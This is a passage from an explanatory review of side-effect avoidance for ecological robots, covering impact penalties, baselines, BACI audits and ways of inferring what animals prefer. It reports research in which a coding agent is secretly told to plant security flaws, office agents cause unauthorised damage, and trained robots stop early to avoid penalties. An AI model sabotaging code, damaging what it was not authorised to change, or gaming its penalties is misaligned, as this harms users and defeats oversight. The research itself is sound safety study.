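The loss ℓₜ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't. α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments to the weight. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.1, a harmful action raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one.

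Overman and Bayati prove that over n steps the average loss can't exceed:

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀) ÷ η + 1) ÷ n

λ₀ is the initial weight, and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the system always choose the fallback. The proof holds for any sequence of situations, but it requires the fallback itself to be harmless. If λ̄ is 2 and λ₀ is 0, the limit in this example is 26% after 100 steps and 6% after 2,100. The guarantee therefore says little about a robot's first days at work.

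The researchers tested the method on language-model agents. In a text-based adventure game, with a target of 10%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while average reward fell only from 54 to 49. In a programming test, the researchers secretly told the agent to put security flaws in about half of its most thorough solutions. With a target of 5%, the share of flawed solutions fell from 55% to 5%, but the share of problems solved also fell from 29% to 14.3%. Always using the fallback would have solved 12%, so most of the drop in flaws came from giving up on the better solutions.

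Calibration brings back part of the problem that impact measures were meant to solve. The overseers don't need a list of harms, but someone has to decide after each action whether it did harm, which requires a definition of harm and a way to detect it. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that such information is often sparse or unreliable. Their guarantee allows for delays, but a delay of up to D steps adds D ÷ n to the limit. A planting robot might work for months before anyone noticed that the newts in a pool had died. They also say the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

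Quiet periods would be another danger for an ecological robot. In the example above, 200 harmless steps lower the weight by 1. A robot that worked through the winter without meeting a nest could start the breeding season with almost no penalty left.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an agent's objectives so that it can't freely trade impact against the task. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and, last, doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that a lower objective can't override a higher one. The paper also adapts attainable utility preservation to agents that can't observe everything, by measuring how an action changes what the agent expects to be true. This is closer to a robot's real situation, but a nest the robot doesn't suspect is there would still add nothing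 to the penalty. The work is theoretical, and putting low impact above the task would suit a survey robot better than one that is supposed to change the land.

Other recent work uses the same kind of subtraction for harms that somebody has defined. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the expected outcome and subtracts a weighted harm rate, measured against a reference action. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), researchers penalised language-model agents for doing favours that harmed an absent team. The share of risky favours that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the share of all favours that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

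### What has been tried on robots

The tests of relative reachability, attainable utility preservation and future tasks described above all took place in software, as did the closest household equivalent. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation*, Ni, Ehsani and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to carry an object through a home. They penalised it for the total distance of all other objects from their starting places, so nobody had to list which objects were fragile.

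Without the penalty, the robot completed 82.7% of its tasks, but only 35.5% without moving anything else. With the penalty applied from the start of training, it completed 18% of its tasks, and many robots trained this way learned to avoid moving other things by stopping early. With the penalty added only after it had learned the task, the robot completed 80.1% of its tasks, and 46.5% without moving anything else. In about a third of all attempts, it still completed the task but moved something else.

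People can also supply the penalty. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), a simulated robot chooses when to ask for help and in what form, such as having a person approve or correct an action. The robot learns, for example, that breaking a vase on a hard floor is worse than breaking one on carpet. The method assumes that people answer immediately and accurately, and animals can't answer.

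Research on physical robots has mostly dealt with harms someone had already identified. In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024) had two small wheeled robots make deliveries indoors. The robots started with no information about side effects, but a central monitor already had a model of these effects. It gave the robots a joint penalty for entering marked places, divided the blame between them, and had them plan new routes. Dividing blame this way could be useful for fleets, since two drones may cause a disturbance that neither would cause alone. But Rustagi and Saisubramanian rank the task above avoiding side effects, while Nayebi ranks them the other way round.

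Robots can fail even when someone explicitly states a prohibition. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026), a robot arm trained only on positive instructions succeeded in 91.6% of trials when told what to do, but in 12.4% when told what not to do. Further training raised the second figure to 88.8%, but the robot still failed about one time in nine, and the training addresses only prohibitions that someone has stated.

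Harms that nobody mentions have caused real damage too. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) describes an experiment in which the language model GPT-6-Astra controlled a robot arm. Its tasks were to wipe a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, and to carry a cup of water along a path that passed over one. The paper reports that failures seen in simulation also caused physical damage on the real arm. Each task was run only once, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen.

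Some robots can learn from such accidents. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a robot swung its rear into a cabinet while turning, and its software then wrote a rule to check, before every move, the area its base would sweep. A planting robot that learned only this way would have no rule about pools until it had destroyed one.

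## Do impact measures work in a living ecosystem?

Impact penalties depend on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large change is probably for the worse (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*). This is reasonable in a living room, but it fails on a drained bog, where people have sent in a robot because they want the place to change.

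### Restoration means changing things

If a robot blocks the drainage ditches on a bog, the water rises, young birches die and bog moss spreads. People want all of these changes, but if the reward covers only blocked ditches, an impact measure counts the rest as deviations. The robot does nothing if the penalty weight β is high, but may flood areas nobody wanted flooded if it is low.

Adjusting β can't solve this, because the penalty depends on how much changes and not on whether the change is good. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant controller that is penalized for each kilogram of waste and so would choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a robot penalized for each kilogram of plants it crushes would drive through 5 kilograms of orchids to avoid crushing 50 kilograms of bramble.

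One reply is to penalise only unauthorised changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for software agents in simulated offices. Its benchmark of 201 tasks specifies what the user has authorised and counts any other change as damage. Across 11 language models, agents caused such damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs in which they achieved the user's goal. An ecologist could likewise authorise higher water and dying birches within a mapped area, and penalise any other change.

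However, nobody can monitor everything on a bog, whereas an office computer can record every change. Authorised changes also have further effects. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to identify the effects of completing the task, so that the robot has no reason to undo them. This would protect the new moss, but it would also remove the penalty when rising water floods a curlew's nest, so the ecologist would have to list nests separately. They also suggest that the robot ask a person when the penalty is high, which would help if it could predict the flooding before it blocked the ditch.

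### Ecosystems change by themselves

Abandoned pasture turns into scrub and then woodland, a process ecologists call *succession*. If an impact measure uses the starting state as its baseline, a robot with a gripper could improve its score by pulling up birch seedlings. Even then, it might fail to keep the starting state within reach because, as Turner notes, irreversible changes often make this impossible.

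The inaction baseline removes this incentive, but someone has to forecast what the pasture would be like without the robot. Small differences can make such forecasts useless. In one textbook model, an insect population changes each year according to:

next year's x = 3.9 × x × (1 − x)

Here x is the population as a share of its maximum. A population that starts at 40% is at 12% ten years later, while one that starts at 40.4% is at 41%. If a robot's visit caused that initial difference, the visit would count as more than tripling the population under an impact measure that compared populations after ten years. If the measure compared them after eight years, the same visit would count as cutting the population by more than a third. Many real populations are steadier than this, but they also depend on weather that nobody can predict years in advance.

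Lindner and colleagues point out that in such surroundings almost anything the robot does incurs a large penalty, so it does best by staying still. Designers often start with a high β and lower it until the robot becomes useful. But one small reduction may take the robot from doing nothing to doing harm, because the measure can't distinguish real damage from chaotic change.

A better comparison would use probabilities. Lindner and colleagues take this idea from the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The designer would simulate the pasture many times under different weather, with and without the robot, and compare the two ranges of outcomes. Random rises and falls would largely cancel out, while draining a pool would shift the whole range. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version.

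This approach still needs a sound model of the ecosystem. *The Forecast Trap* (Carl Boettiger, 2022) uses examples from fisheries to show that the model with the most accurate forecasts can lead managers to worse decisions. A designer therefore can't choose a baseline model just by how well it predicted last year's counts.

Doing nothing may also be a dangerous baseline. If a robot operates a wetland's sluice gates, leaving them alone during heavy rain could flood every nest. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a default policy that experts know to be safe as the baseline instead, although writing one takes time and isn't always possible.

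### Harm next spring or over the hill

A planting robot could carry a fungus that kills frogs from one pool to another on its wheels. When it drives away, the second pool looks as it would have if the robot had never come, so a stepwise comparison detects no impact. Simulating the following months would reveal the harm only if the model included the fungus, which requires someone to have anticipated it. Robots can also miss effects that occur far away. The black bear that walked nearly 7 kilometres after a drone flight would soon have left the area that a survey robot monitors.

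Simulated futures can also exaggerate harm. The usual method assumes that the robot does nothing after its current action. If a robot digs a hole for a sapling, the method penalizes it for leaving the hole open, even though the robot is about to fill it. Lindner and colleagues recommend simulating what the robot would actually do next.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, put the argument about correcting objectives late into mathematical form. In their model, the robot starts with an uncertain objective, and a person later reveals the true one. If p is the probability that this happens at each step, the robot should act as if its reward in state s were:

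(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average value still achievable from s

The averages cover all the objectives the person might reveal. The second term gives the robot a reason to keep its options open, much as an impact penalty does. But this term disappears as p approaches zero, so the argument offers little protection against harm that takes decades to discover.

The researchers tested attainable utility preservation in two gridworlds. After ten steps, they replaced the agent's original objective with a random one, and they repeated this for 1,000 random objectives. In a world where a box could get stuck in a corner, the agent with the penalty did better than an agent without it on 78% of the objectives. In a world with a moving pedestrian, it did better on only 49%. Turner and colleagues write that choosing a baseline is still "more of an art than a science".

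The most practical protection against slow harm is to start small, as with a trial seeding. If the robot visits only a few pools before the next breeding season, even a mistake nobody predicted does limited damage.

### A puddle or a breeding pool

Suppose a robot could permanently fill in either a rain puddle or the only pool where newts breed. If the robot's state representation includes only whether each one exists, relative reachability gives both losses the same penalty, 0.5β, because each makes half of the four possible states unreachable.

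The designer could add detail by recording newt numbers at nine levels. The breeding pool then has ten possible conditions, including destruction, and the whole site has 20 states. If all 20 could otherwise still occur, destroying the pool rules out 18 and incurs a penalty of 0.9β, while destroying the puddle still incurs 0.5β. But if the designer records nine water depths in the puddle and only whether the pool exists, the penalties are reversed. This could easily happen, because a depth sensor is cheap and counting newts takes an expert.

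Lindner and colleagues describe a way to set priorities directly. The designer scores the site on several goals, such as "newts can breed here next spring", and gives each goal a weight. The researchers consider the choice of these values an open problem. Errors in the values would mislead the robot just as errors in a reward do.

Ecologists face the same choice when they use reinforcement learning to make conservation decisions. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and Boettiger (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, apply it to setting fishing quotas and to managing ecosystems that can suddenly collapse. An invented fishery shows how much depends on the reward. Suppose the fish stock grows each year by:

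growth = 0.4 × N × (1 − N ÷ 1,000)

Software rewarded only for long-term catch would keep the fish stock at 500 tonnes, where the fleet can take 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. If local seabirds need a stock of 700 tonnes to raise their chicks, keeping it at that level would reduce the sustainable catch to 84 tonnes a year. Better learning would never lead the software to choose 700 tonnes, because the birds don't affect its reward.

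Someone therefore has to decide whether the birds are worth 16 tonnes of fish a year. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (Chapman, Boettiger and colleagues, 2022) uses examples from fisheries and climate policy to examine who gets to make such decisions and how reinforcement learning can shift power between the people who use a resource, governing bodies and private companies. A company that supplies the software and writes its reward may settle a political question before the public hears of it. The same could happen with a robot's impact measure, since choosing what to record may look purely technical.

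### Small impacts from many robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated a fleet of underwater robots that collect chemical samples and may have traces of chemicals around them. One robot near a coral does negligible harm, but several together can damage it. Testing each robot alone would therefore miss this risk.

Their blame-sharing method penalises each robot according to how much it could have reduced the harm. When the two wheeled robots used it in an indoor version of the coral task, harmful situations fell from about 40% to 10%. The layout made some of these situations unavoidable. An earlier method, adapted from one for single robots, did slightly worse than no penalty, at 47%.

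The result also depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the fleet. Rustagi and Saisubramanian use:

penalty = β × ln(αN + 1)

N is the number of robots involved and α sets how sensitive the penalty is to that number. With α and β both equal to 1, the first robot adds 0.69 to the penalty and the eleventh adds only 0.09. This suits a corridor that ten robots have already blocked, but it would be badly wrong for a coral that survives ten robots and dies when the eleventh arrives.

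Impacts can also add up over time and across operators who don't know about each other. If each of 50 missions destroys 2% of the remaining habitat, only 36% is left (0.98⁵⁰). Yet if every operator uses the site's condition on arrival as the baseline, each will report a loss of just 2%. A shared limit on total loss, measured from one fixed baseline, would prevent this. With a limit of 10%, the site would close to robots after five missions. Enforcing the limit would require a record of every operator's missions and someone with the authority to close the site.

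### Finding out what would have happened

Ecologists have long needed to estimate what a place would have been like without a road, a dam or a new reserve. One standard method is the *before-after-control-impact* design, or BACI. They survey the affected site and a similar unaffected one, both before and after the change, and calculate:

effect = (impact after − impact before) − (control after − control before)

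Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. Suppose survey robots start work on a marsh where lapwings nest, and a similar marsh nearby has no robots.

| | Nests before | Nests after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh with robots | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Marsh without robots | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The estimated effect is 4 − 10 = −6 nests. A before-after comparison would suggest that the robots added four nests, because it leaves out the good spring that helped lapwings on both marshes. Comparing the marshes only afterwards would suggest that the robots reduced the number of nests by 16, because it ignores the ten-nest gap between the marshes before the robots arrived.

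This calculation assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without robots both marshes would have gained the same number of nests. If nest counts would have grown by the same percentage on both marshes, the marsh with robots would have reached 48 nests without them, and the effect is −4. The method also fails if frightened lapwings move to the control marsh, because each pair that moves counts twice, as a loss on one marsh and a gain on the other.

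In *Simple study designs in ecology produce inaccurate estimates of biodiversity responses*, Christie, Amano and colleagues measured how inaccurate simpler designs are. They simulated a population with a known true response, using values from 47 real datasets to make it realistic, and tested five designs with different numbers of sites.

| Design | Correct direction | Correct direction and within 30% of the true effect |
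|---|---|---|
| Before-after-control-impact | At least 94% | At least 66% |
| Randomised trial | At least 91% | At least 51% |
| Before-after | About 76% | At least 22% |
| Control-impact | About 75% | At least 20% |
| After only | About 50% | At least 9% |

Surveying more sites made the before-after control-impact (BACI) design more accurate but did little for the three simplest designs, whose estimates mostly became more precise while remaining wrong. An operator who starts counting birds only after the robots arrive is about as likely to be wrong as right about whether the robots helped or harmed them.

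The evidence that BACI outperforms randomised trials is less convincing. Pescott and Stewart (2022), in *Simulation-based study design accuracy weights are not generalisable*, object that the simulated trials used only measurements taken after the intervention. Ecologists who go to the trouble of randomising sites would probably survey them beforehand too, and a trial that used those surveys should do at least as well as BACI.

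Real data support the use of control sites. *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs* (Christie, Abecasis and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed parts of 49 datasets from BACI studies, some of them randomised, as if the researchers had used simpler designs. In the non-randomised datasets, before-after comparisons were by far the most biased. Control-impact comparisons came much closer to BACI than they had in the simulation. The datasets may not be typical, because researchers may choose BACI where they expect simpler designs to fail. Of 4,260 studies that tested conservation measures, only 23% used BACI or randomisation.

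Weak designs can also hide harm. *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* (Haristoy, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) combined 53 experiments that reduced water flow and found that effects were twice as large in BACI designs as in simpler ones. But the analysis ignored the direction of each effect, which makes noisy estimates look larger. BACI estimates are often noisy, so this may explain part of the difference.

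### What an audit can and can't do

A BACI study can show an operator or regulator whether a season of robot missions changed the number of nests. But the surveys have to begin before the first mission, and suitable control sites can be scarce. *Developing a new protocol for monitoring vegetation in limestone pavement* recommends at least two control plots but acknowledges that the extra work may be prohibitive. Unlike people who study dams or droughts, robot operators can choose at random which of several marshes the robots visit first, which gives them a randomised trial with surveys before and after.

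Small effects are hard to detect even with a good design. If each of the four nest counts in the lapwing example has a standard error of 3, the standard error of the effect is √(4 × 3²) = 6. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −18 to +6 nests, so the data are compatible with either serious harm or no harm. Halving the standard error would take about four times as much sampling.

An audit can't guide each action, because the robot has to decide where to fly before the season's nests have succeeded or failed. It also measures only the combined effect of all the flights. If 500 flights caused the marsh to lose six nests, we can't tell from the audit which flights did the damage, or whether flying higher would have prevented it.

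People can still use the result to revise the next season's objective. Ecologists call this cycle of acting, monitoring and adjusting the plan *adaptive management*. Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, explore what it has in common with reinforcement learning, which also improves decisions through experience. However, managers can decide that they were pursuing the wrong goal, whereas a reinforcement learner keeps pursuing its reward until somebody changes that reward.

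Using the audit result as the robot's reward would be risky. The formula subtracts any gain at the control marsh, so a robot that could reach that marsh would improve its score by scaring the lapwings there.

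## How can a robot learn what matters to animals that cannot tell it?

Software usually learns what people want from their ratings, demonstrations and comparisons, as Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. A rating scores a result, a demonstration shows how to achieve it, a correction identifies the wrong step, and a refusal prevents further damage.

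Animals give almost none of this feedback. A bird that flies away is refusing in a sense, but a hungry bird may have to stay and feed. Researchers therefore need other evidence of what matters to animals.

### What a mink will pay for a swim

Animal-welfare scientists can find out how much an animal wants something by making it work for access. The experimenter might fit a door with weights and make it heavier each day. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains the reasoning, which comes from economics. If the animal keeps using the door as the price rises, the thing behind it resembles a necessity. If visits drop off quickly, it resembles a luxury. The usual measure is:

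elasticity = percentage change in visits ÷ percentage change in price

If doubling the weight cuts visits to food by 10% and visits to a toy by 60%, the elasticities are −0.1 and −0.6, so demand for food is much less sensitive to the weight. Researchers also record the *reservation price*, the heaviest weight the animal will move to get any access at all.

In the best-known experiment, published in 2001, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough tested mink from a stock fur farmers had bred for over 70 generations. Science News reports that eight males and eight females each had their own set of compartments. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a later review, describes the procedure. The mink had never experienced open water. They explored eight compartments freely for two days, then had to push weighted doors to enter them on five successive days. The compartments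 offered such things as a nest box, a platform, toys, empty space, and a pool 15 to 20 centimetres deep.

The mink spent more effort on the pool than on any other resource. They would push a heavier door to reach it than to reach anything else, and their demand for it fell least as the doors grew heavier. When the researchers shut the mink out of the pool, the animals' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose about as much as when they went without food. This measurement provides a separate check on the mink's choices. Mason's *Using economic techniques* summarises a longer study in which the heaviest doors weighed about 2 kilograms, more than an average mink.

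*Cows are highly motivated to access a grooming substrate* reports a similar result. Ten cows pushed about as much weight for a mechanical brush as for fresh feed, and less for an empty space. The comparison with feed is imprecise, because the researchers could not withhold food for days and had to change the procedure.

Choice test results depend on how the experimenter sets up the choice. In *Is out of sight out of mind?*, six mink worked for the same four resources with and without cues to the resources at the point of choice. The cues changed four of the five measures of motivation, but not the most work the mink would do for a resource. An animal can also choose only among the options offered, so a test of pools and toys can't show whether it would rather have no machines nearby.

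Wild animals won't queue at weighted doors, but ecologists have a field version of the test. They mix food with sand in a tray, so that it becomes harder to find as the animal eats. In the ecologist Joel Brown's 1988 model, the animal gives up when its harvest rate H falls to:

H = C + P + M

How much food an animal leaves in a tray depends on the energy it uses to forage, the danger it perceives and the value of whatever else it could be doing. A robot's operator could put trays of food under a drone's flight path and in similar places without flights. If animals left more food under the flight path, the difference would indicate how much they would give up to avoid the drone. The animals at both sites would have to be equally hungry, since a starving mouse may empty the tray however frightened it is.

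### What a track reveals and a fence hides

Collars and tags record what animals choose in their own surroundings. *Habitat-selection models* compare where an animal goes with where it could have gone. The simplest measure is:

selection ratio = share of time spent in a habitat ÷ share of the available land

Suppose deer spend 60% of their time in forest, which covers 40% of their range, and the rest on grassland, which covers the other 60%. Dividing the share of time by the share of land gives 1.5 for forest and 0.67 for grassland, so the deer seem to prefer forest. But if a fence cuts them off from two-thirds of the grassland, forest is 67% of the land they can reach, and the ratios become 0.9 for forest and 1.2 for grassland. The same tracks now suggest that the deer prefer grassland. Fear of wolves or people can confine animals as a fence does, but it doesn't appear on a map.

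More detailed models compare each recorded step with other steps the animal could have taken from the same point. *Inverse reinforcement learning* considers the whole route and searches for a reward function under which that route would be close to the best one. If a deer crosses bare ground to reach water, a model of single steps may rate the bare ground as somewhat attractive, while inverse reinforcement learning can attribute the whole journey to the water.

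In 2018, Hirakawa and colleagues used the method to fill gaps in the tracks of streaked shearwaters, a seabird, and Yamaguchi and colleagues applied it to roundworms moving across a plate that was warmer at one end. Well-fed worms headed for the temperature they had grown up at, while starved worms moved away from it. A reward function learned from well-fed animals can therefore be wrong for hungry ones of the same species.

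Many reward functions can explain the same animal's route. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every route equally good, so it fits any route the animal takes. An accurate prediction of tomorrow's route may therefore still be based on the wrong reasons for the animal's choice.

A flight planner often doesn't need to know why animals gather where they do. If a map shows that deer crowd into one valley, the drone should avoid the valley whether the deer like it or have nowhere else to go. The reason matters more for a restoration robot, which might otherwise plant more forest for deer that are short of grass.

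### Calls, faces and their labels

Software can sort some animal calls by the situation that produced them. Briefer and colleagues (2022) collected 7,414 calls from 411 pigs, from birth to slaughter, and trained a neural network to separate calls made in good situations from calls made in bad ones. The network classified about 92% of the calls correctly. In 2025, a related team reported about 89% accuracy across seven hoofed species, including cattle, sheep and horses.

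The researchers chose the labels by judging the situation, counting nursing as good and castration as bad. Those judgements are reasonable, but the pigs could not confirm them. The network therefore reproduces people's judgements, and it may be least reliable where people most need help, such as in deciding whether a goat minds a robot ten metres away. Software that assesses pain from the faces of mice or sheep also relies on human labels.

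Larger models cover more species, but have added less to our understanding of what animals' sounds mean. NatureLM-audio, from the non-profit Earth Species Project, takes in a recording and a written question, and can identify species and describe sounds. DolphinGemma, which Google announced in 2025 with the Wild Dolphin Project, predicts which sound is likely to come next in a dolphin's sequence. Neither model translates animal sounds, and predicting a dolphin's next whistle doesn't require knowing what any whistle means.

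As with the starfish detector, many alarms would be false because the targets are rare. If 2% of the calls near a robot signalled distress and the software was right about 90% of calls, only about one alarm in six would be genuine. The robot could still back off in response to them, because leaving too early usually does little harm.

### Wanting something and doing well

Choice tests and tracks measure *preference*, meaning what an animal chooses or works for. *Welfare* is how well the animal's life goes, including its health and how it feels. The two often agree, as when mink showed signs of stress after losing their pool, but they can differ.

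An animal's behaviour does not always show what is good for it. A turtle caught in a net may struggle to escape a robot that has come to cut it free, and if the robot left in response, the turtle would drown. Animals can also be attracted to things that harm them. Mayflies find water by the polarised light it reflects, and some dark, shiny asphalt reflects this light so strongly that they lay their eggs on the road, where the eggs die. Ecologists call such a place an *ecological trap*. A robot that learned what mayflies need by tracking their movements would wrongly infer that asphalt is good for them.

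Designers therefore have to check animals' choices against data on their health, survival and breeding. Preferences are still useful where these data provide little extra information, such as when a robot can survey a colony from the north or the south and the birds consistently tolerate one approach better.

### Counting what others can still do

Suppose a designer has a rough idea of what the animals need. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, show how to put such an idea into a reward. While their agent works, it receives its ordinary task reward r, multiplied by a weight α₁. At the step that ends its work, it receives:

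final reward = α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves behind. Each V is a possible *value function*, which gives the future reward that some other agent could expect from that state, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right one. γ is the usual discount for later rewards. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

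By contrast, attainable utility preservation and Krakovna and colleagues' future-tasks bonus count only what the robot itself could still do. In a simulated kitchen, cooking contaminates the room, and the next cook has an allergy. An agent with no bonus leaves the mess. An agent that plans as if it will be the next cook takes one extra step to clean, which would be enough for itself, but the allergic cook still can't start. The considerate agent takes two steps to disinfect the room, so the next cook can work normally. Similarly, a robot that protected only its own options might preserve the firm ground it drives on and neglect the wet ditch that newts need.

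An agent can sometimes help another a lot while giving up little itself. In an earlier version of *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested two agents that shared one key. By returning the key, the first agent lost 1 point and saved the second 90, so it returned the key once α₂, the weight it gave the second agent's reward, rose above 1/90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second go first, which moved 8 points from the first to the second and left the total unchanged.

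In nearly all the 2022 experiments, the agent knew the other agents' values exactly. Nobody has that knowledge of animals, and the researchers warn that inaccurate values could lead to harm. To see how, suppose a robot is clearing a bank and can leave logs, bare sand or some of each. The designer thinks there is an 80% chance that toads live there and a 20% chance that sand lizards do. The invented values are:

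| What the robot leaves | Value for toads | Value for lizards | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Bare sand | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Some of each | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The formula above uses the expected value, so the robot leaves logs. If the bank is in fact home to lizards, they get nothing, but the robot still records a score of 8. A variant that uses the worst case instead makes the robot leave some of each. Another variant gives no credit for improving on the starting state, to discourage harm without rewarding help. If the bank began with values of 5 and 5, this variant also leads the robot to leave some of each. None of the variants protects an animal that the designer left off the list, such as a burrowing bee.

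The formula also requires a common scale, so someone must decide how many lizard points equal one toad point. If the final reward is likely to be negative, the robot may avoid it by never finishing. The paper proves that this can't happen when every step has a negative reward and later rewards aren't discounted.

Whoever sets the weights decides whose future counts. In one example, an agent gives negative weight to a deer's chance of eating vegetables, so it builds a fence. The 2021 version includes waterways and the climate among the "others" an agent should consider, but doesn't explain how to find a river's value function.

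### Trading places with a cat

Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, fill in the missing values from the robot's own experience. Their agent estimates how good its situation is, then imagines swapping places with another agent and estimates that situation too. Training combines the two:

target = β × own value + (1 − β) × γ × value of the other's place

The weight β is the agent's "selfishness". In a test of the method, a robot shared a room in a small gridworld with a cat that moved at random. In a collision, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The robot earned a point for every step it kept operating, and its reward included no term for the cat.

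Less selfish robots harmed fewer cats. They also learned more slowly and at first survived for less time, partly because harming a cat made it leave the room, which removed the only danger. The programmers hand-coded how the robot put itself in the cat's place, and the robot could imagine the cat's surroundings even when the cat was out of sight.

The method typically errs by projecting the robot's own preferences onto the animal. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat would not. The method handles physical damage better, since a collision is bad for both a ground robot and a hedgehog. It may miss fear entirely. A drone loses nothing when another drone hovers overhead, so if it imagined itself as a tern, it would rate hovering as harmless.

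### Could nests and trails be read as requests?

Shah and colleagues found a source of information that requires no feedback. People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives. If a vase stands unbroken in a busy room, the people there have probably taken care not to break it. The algorithm considers possible reward functions θ and selects the one that best explains the state s₀ that the robot finds:

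θ* = arg max over θ of ln p(s₀ | θ)

To calculate p, it adds up the probabilities of all the past sequences of actions that could have led to s₀.

In small simulated worlds, the robot learned to avoid the vase without an instruction. It also learned that some changes are welcome. In one test, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, so the robot inferred that somebody wanted the train to keep running. It later put in the second battery. Under two impact penalties, using that battery counted as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop. The ability to infer which changes are wanted would be valuable in restoration, where an impact measure can't distinguish them from unwanted ones. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to more complex simulated robots, which could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of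 it.

These methods recover human preferences. It is an open question whether nests and trails could reveal animals' preferences in the same way, but there is some reason for optimism, because a nest shows that a bird chose a site and put work into it, and a worn path shows that animals repeatedly went to the same place.

Such evidence helps only when the animals' preferences affect how likely it is to appear. Suppose there is a 50% chance that deer value a certain spring. If they do, a trail to it will form 90% of the time, and otherwise only 10% of the time. Finding a trail then raises the probability that they value the spring from 50% to 90%. But if a fence funnels every deer past the spring, a trail will form 90% of the time either way, and finding one leaves the probability at 50%. The robot therefore needs information about the fence to interpret the trail. Shah and colleagues' algorithm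 likewise needs a model of how its world works to identify which features people created.

Two of its limits would be worse outdoors. In one test, the vase stood far from the person's usual route. The person had never had to avoid it, so the robot inferred nothing and broke it. Shah and colleagues also note that people want oxygen in the air but have done nothing to put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't discover this preference. Seabirds have similarly never had to work for a sky without drones, so they have left no evidence at their colony that they want one.

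The other difficulty is that people have shaped most of the places where ecological robots work. A farm's hedges and drains reflect what the farmer wanted, so the algorithm could learn to keep a field drained even if the snipe that once nested there needed it wet.

### People who speak for animals

An ecologist can compare two flight plans or reject one on a plover's behalf, so the robot can learn through ordinary methods of learning from human feedback. But the ecologist's ratings will reflect any mistakes ecologists make about the species, such as assuming that a still animal is calm. An ecologist who works for the operator may also hesitate to ground the robot.

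New Zealand offers a model of a more independent representative. A 2017 law made the Whanganui River and its surroundings a legal person, Te Awa Tupua. Two people act together in its name, one nominated by the Māori tribes with interests in the river and the other by the government. The law came out of a settlement with the Whanganui tribes, who regard the river as an ancestor, and its purpose wasn't to protect individual animals. A guardian for a reef could still have the right to see a robot's records, object to its goals and stop its missions. The guardian would have the authority to complain, but still wouldn't know what a fish experiences. Because they would represent the whole reef, they might also approve of killing starfish.

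Animal-ethics committees combine several viewpoints. In Australia they must include a vet, a researcher, someone committed to animal welfare and an independent layperson. Committees usually judge a plan before work starts, so they can set limits but can't respond to each flight. They also disagree with one another. Plous and Herzog (2001) asked committees to review 150 research proposals that other American committees had already reviewed. The two sets of decisions agreed no more often than chance would predict. A robot trained on one committee's approvals might therefore learn that committee's habits rather than a standard that committees share.

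### Language models as judges

A language model could review every decision a robot makes, which no committee has time to do, but it might not give animals any weight. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist, meaning that the statements discriminate by species, but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur more often than meat, in line with Western custom. Someone who thinks eating meat is acceptable would agree with some of these verdicts, but the pattern suggests that the models repeat common opinion. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) uses a shorter test, ANIMA, with 26 questions on 13 aspects of moral reasoning about animals. It runs each model 30 times, which reduces random error but doesn't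 broaden the range of cases.

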